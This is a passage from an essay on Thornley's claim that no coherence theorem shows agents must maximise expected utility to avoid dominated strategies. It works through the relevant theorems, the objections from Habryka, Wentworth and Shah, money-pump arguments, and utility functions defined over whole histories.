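Thornley mainly disputes the claim, which he finds in many papers and posts on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He went through the theorems they cite and found none that establishes this claim.

| Theorem | Conclusion, according to Thornley | Is it about dominated strategies? |
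| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if expected utility represents them | No |
| Savage's | A similar equivalence, with probabilities constructed from the agent's preferences | No |
| Bolker and Jeffrey's | Another equivalence of the same type | No |
| Cox's | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | No |
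| Dutch book theorems | An agent is open to a sure loss if and only if its beliefs violate the laws of probability, or it updates them by a rule other than conditionalisation | Yes, but only for beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

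Thornley also examines Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities. He says Omohundro overlooks Completeness, and so mistakes acyclic preferences for transitive ones and transitive preferences for a complete ranking. Omohundro also overlooks Continuity. For choices under risk, Omohundro adapts Jerry Green's argument, which assumes every axiom except Independence.

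The complete class theorem comes closest to what Thornley's opponents need. Suppose a shopkeeper has to choose her stock before she knows the weather. The table shows her utility in each case.

| Stock | Rain | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrellas | 4 | 1 |
| Sunglasses | 1 | 4 |
| Newspapers | 2 | 2 |

If she tosses a coin to choose between umbrellas and sunglasses, her expected utility is 2.5 in either kind of weather, so stocking newspapers is a dominated policy. Stocking newspapers also fails to maximise expected utility, whatever the probability of rain. If that probability is r, the expected utility is 1 + 3r for umbrellas and 4 − 3r for sunglasses, and at least one of these is always 2.5 or more.

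The theorem thus lets us find probabilities for any undominated policy. It doesn't produce the utilities, which we had to write in the table before applying it. Writing them there assumes completeness. If the shopkeeper had a preferential gap between two of the results she might get in the rain, no single column of numbers could describe her preferences. The assumption is easy to miss because we make it when we decide to use numbers, and it isn't among the theorem's stated conditions.

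Thornley's survey shows that none of the cited theorems establishes the claim his opponents attribute to it. That claim is false without added premises, so no future theorem can establish it without them. No ordinary expected-utility function represents Vera, but if she satisfies the other axioms and looks ahead, she never follows a dominated plan in a finite series of offers. Petersen's results supply further counterexamples, in which agents have preferential gaps instead of Vera's ranking.

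### The quarrel over the name

Many readers objected to Thornley's title. One asked how von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem could fail to be a coherence theorem, and said Thornley might as well claim that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem isn't really about voting because it assumes certain conditions on a good voting system. Others preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that if an agent avoids some sort of self-defeating behaviour, we can view it as having some sort of coherence. Which behaviour counts as self-defeating is partly a matter of judgment.

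In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley answers that he never meant to deny that these theorems exist, that he defines "coherence theorem" in his second sentence, and that his definition matches common usage. His more substantial reply is that however we fill in the two blanks in Yudkowsky's definition, either no theorem fits it or the theorems that fit it don't support the conclusion that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

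Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this was fine. He takes "coherence theorem" to name a rough category, and the definition of a category shouldn't depend on whether the arguments people build on its members are valid.

Habryka is right about how we usually name groups of theorems, and a longer title would have misled fewer people. But his point doesn't answer Thornley's objection, because an argument from a theorem to a prediction about AI systems needs a particular theorem, not just a category of theorems.

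Wentworth also thinks that people cite the wrong theorem, though for a different reason. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent knows the probability of every outcome. Wentworth wants a theorem that explains why an agent would have probabilities at all, and he prefers Dutch book theorems and the complete class theorem. He regards Completeness and Acyclicity as conditions of coherence, but not Independence. He argues that the profit from exploiting someone who violates Independence depends on the stated probabilities being correct. Such exploitation is like statistical arbitrage, which the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management relied on before it collapsed in the 1990s.

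Part of this objection has a good answer. The theorem needs only one source of known chances, such as a fair coin, from which we can work out the agent's other probabilities. If someone finds a 60% chance of A, and otherwise B, exactly as good as getting A if it rains and B if it doesn't, we can say they give rain a 60% probability. Wentworth replies that this requires a clean division between the part of the agent that forms beliefs and the part that makes decisions, which some agents may lack.

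His complaint about arbitrage doesn't apply to Gustafsson's pumps. The game-show contestant's reasons for paying depend on the chances, but she ends up a dollar worse off whichever ball the host draws. The same is true of the pump against Allais's choices. An exploiter who was wrong about every probability would still profit, as long as the contestant's own beliefs led her to pay.

Wentworth's alternatives also don't help with Completeness. They could explain where an agent's probabilities come from, but Dutch books concern only beliefs, and the complete class theorem takes utilities as given.

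### Writing the premises into a theorem

Thornley contrasts theorems, which mathematicians can prove without substantive assumptions, with money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions that may be false. The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs no substantive assumptions only because it is a conditional, which doesn't assert that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms.

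We can do the same with a money pump. Take the six shared premises and write them in front of the conclusion:

If the six premises are true, then rational preferences are acyclic.

This is a theorem, and the upfront pump supplies its proof.

If we do this for each axiom and add von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, we can prove that if all the premises in the table hold, an agent's preferences can be represented by an expected utility function. This conditional can be called a coherence theorem. But someone who rejects Decision-Tree Separability or the demand for caution can accept the whole proof and still reject the conclusion about actual agents. Calling the argument a theorem moves its assumptions into the if-clause but doesn't make any of them more likely to be true.

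Some of a theorem's assumptions are in its setup rather than its if-clause. For example, suppose a function describes an agent's behaviour by assigning to each pair of options in a finite set the one the agent chooses. If these choices contain no cycle, they maximise some utility function.

To prove this, suppose that every option lost to some other option. We could then go from each option to one that beats it, and since there are only finitely many, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, completing a cycle. So some option beats all the others. We give it the highest number, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

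The theorem's set-up excludes preferential gaps (and ties) before we state any condition, because it describes choices with a function. A function assigns exactly one choice to each pair, the same one every time, so none describes Ms. T., who sometimes chooses research and sometimes teaching. The theorem therefore derives a utility function from more than the absence of cycles, though that seems to be its only assumption.

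A money-pump argument needs different premises if it is used to predict behaviour. Gustafsson's version of Decision-Tree Separability concerns which choices are rational. Thornley points out that a prediction would need the claim that advanced AI systems' dispositions to choose don't in fact depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach. He finds this implausible, since such systems may remember their past decisions better than people do. His own policy is compatible with Gustafsson's principle but conflicts with the claim about dispositions.

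### Utility over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate problem for coherence arguments. He objected to Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, arguing that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) reports this objection and concludes that Shah is broadly correct, but that the issue is more complicated than he suggests.

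The construction is simple if utilities can belong to whole histories, which are complete records of what happens and what the agent does. A history gets utility 1 if the agent acts throughout as it is in fact disposed to act, and 0 otherwise. The agent's own behaviour then yields utility 1 whatever chance events occur, so its expected utility is also 1, the maximum. This works even for a machine that twitches at random, if we treat each twitch as its response to that exact moment.

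Thornley denies that we can represent an agent with preferential gaps as maximising expected utility. This need not conflict with Shah's construction, because Thornley is talking about the agent's preferences over prospects such as jobs and sums of money, while Shah uses only the agent's behaviour and assigns utilities to histories.

If we allow utilities over histories, there is a coherence theorem even on Thornley's definition. The statement "An agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility" becomes true, because we can represent every agent's behaviour that way. But the theorem is useless for prediction, since it excludes no behaviour. A theorem with practical consequences has to restrict what the utilities can depend on. That restriction is another substantive premise, like Gustafsson's limits on how finely we may describe outcomes.

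What we can learn from watching an agent depends on the same premise. Thornley describes an agent that chooses A over B, then trades A for B, but declines to trade B for A plus a dollar. We can infer a preferential gap if we know that the agent cares about A, B and money but not about the order of the offers. But if we have only the record of its choices, some utility function over histories fits the refusal equally well.
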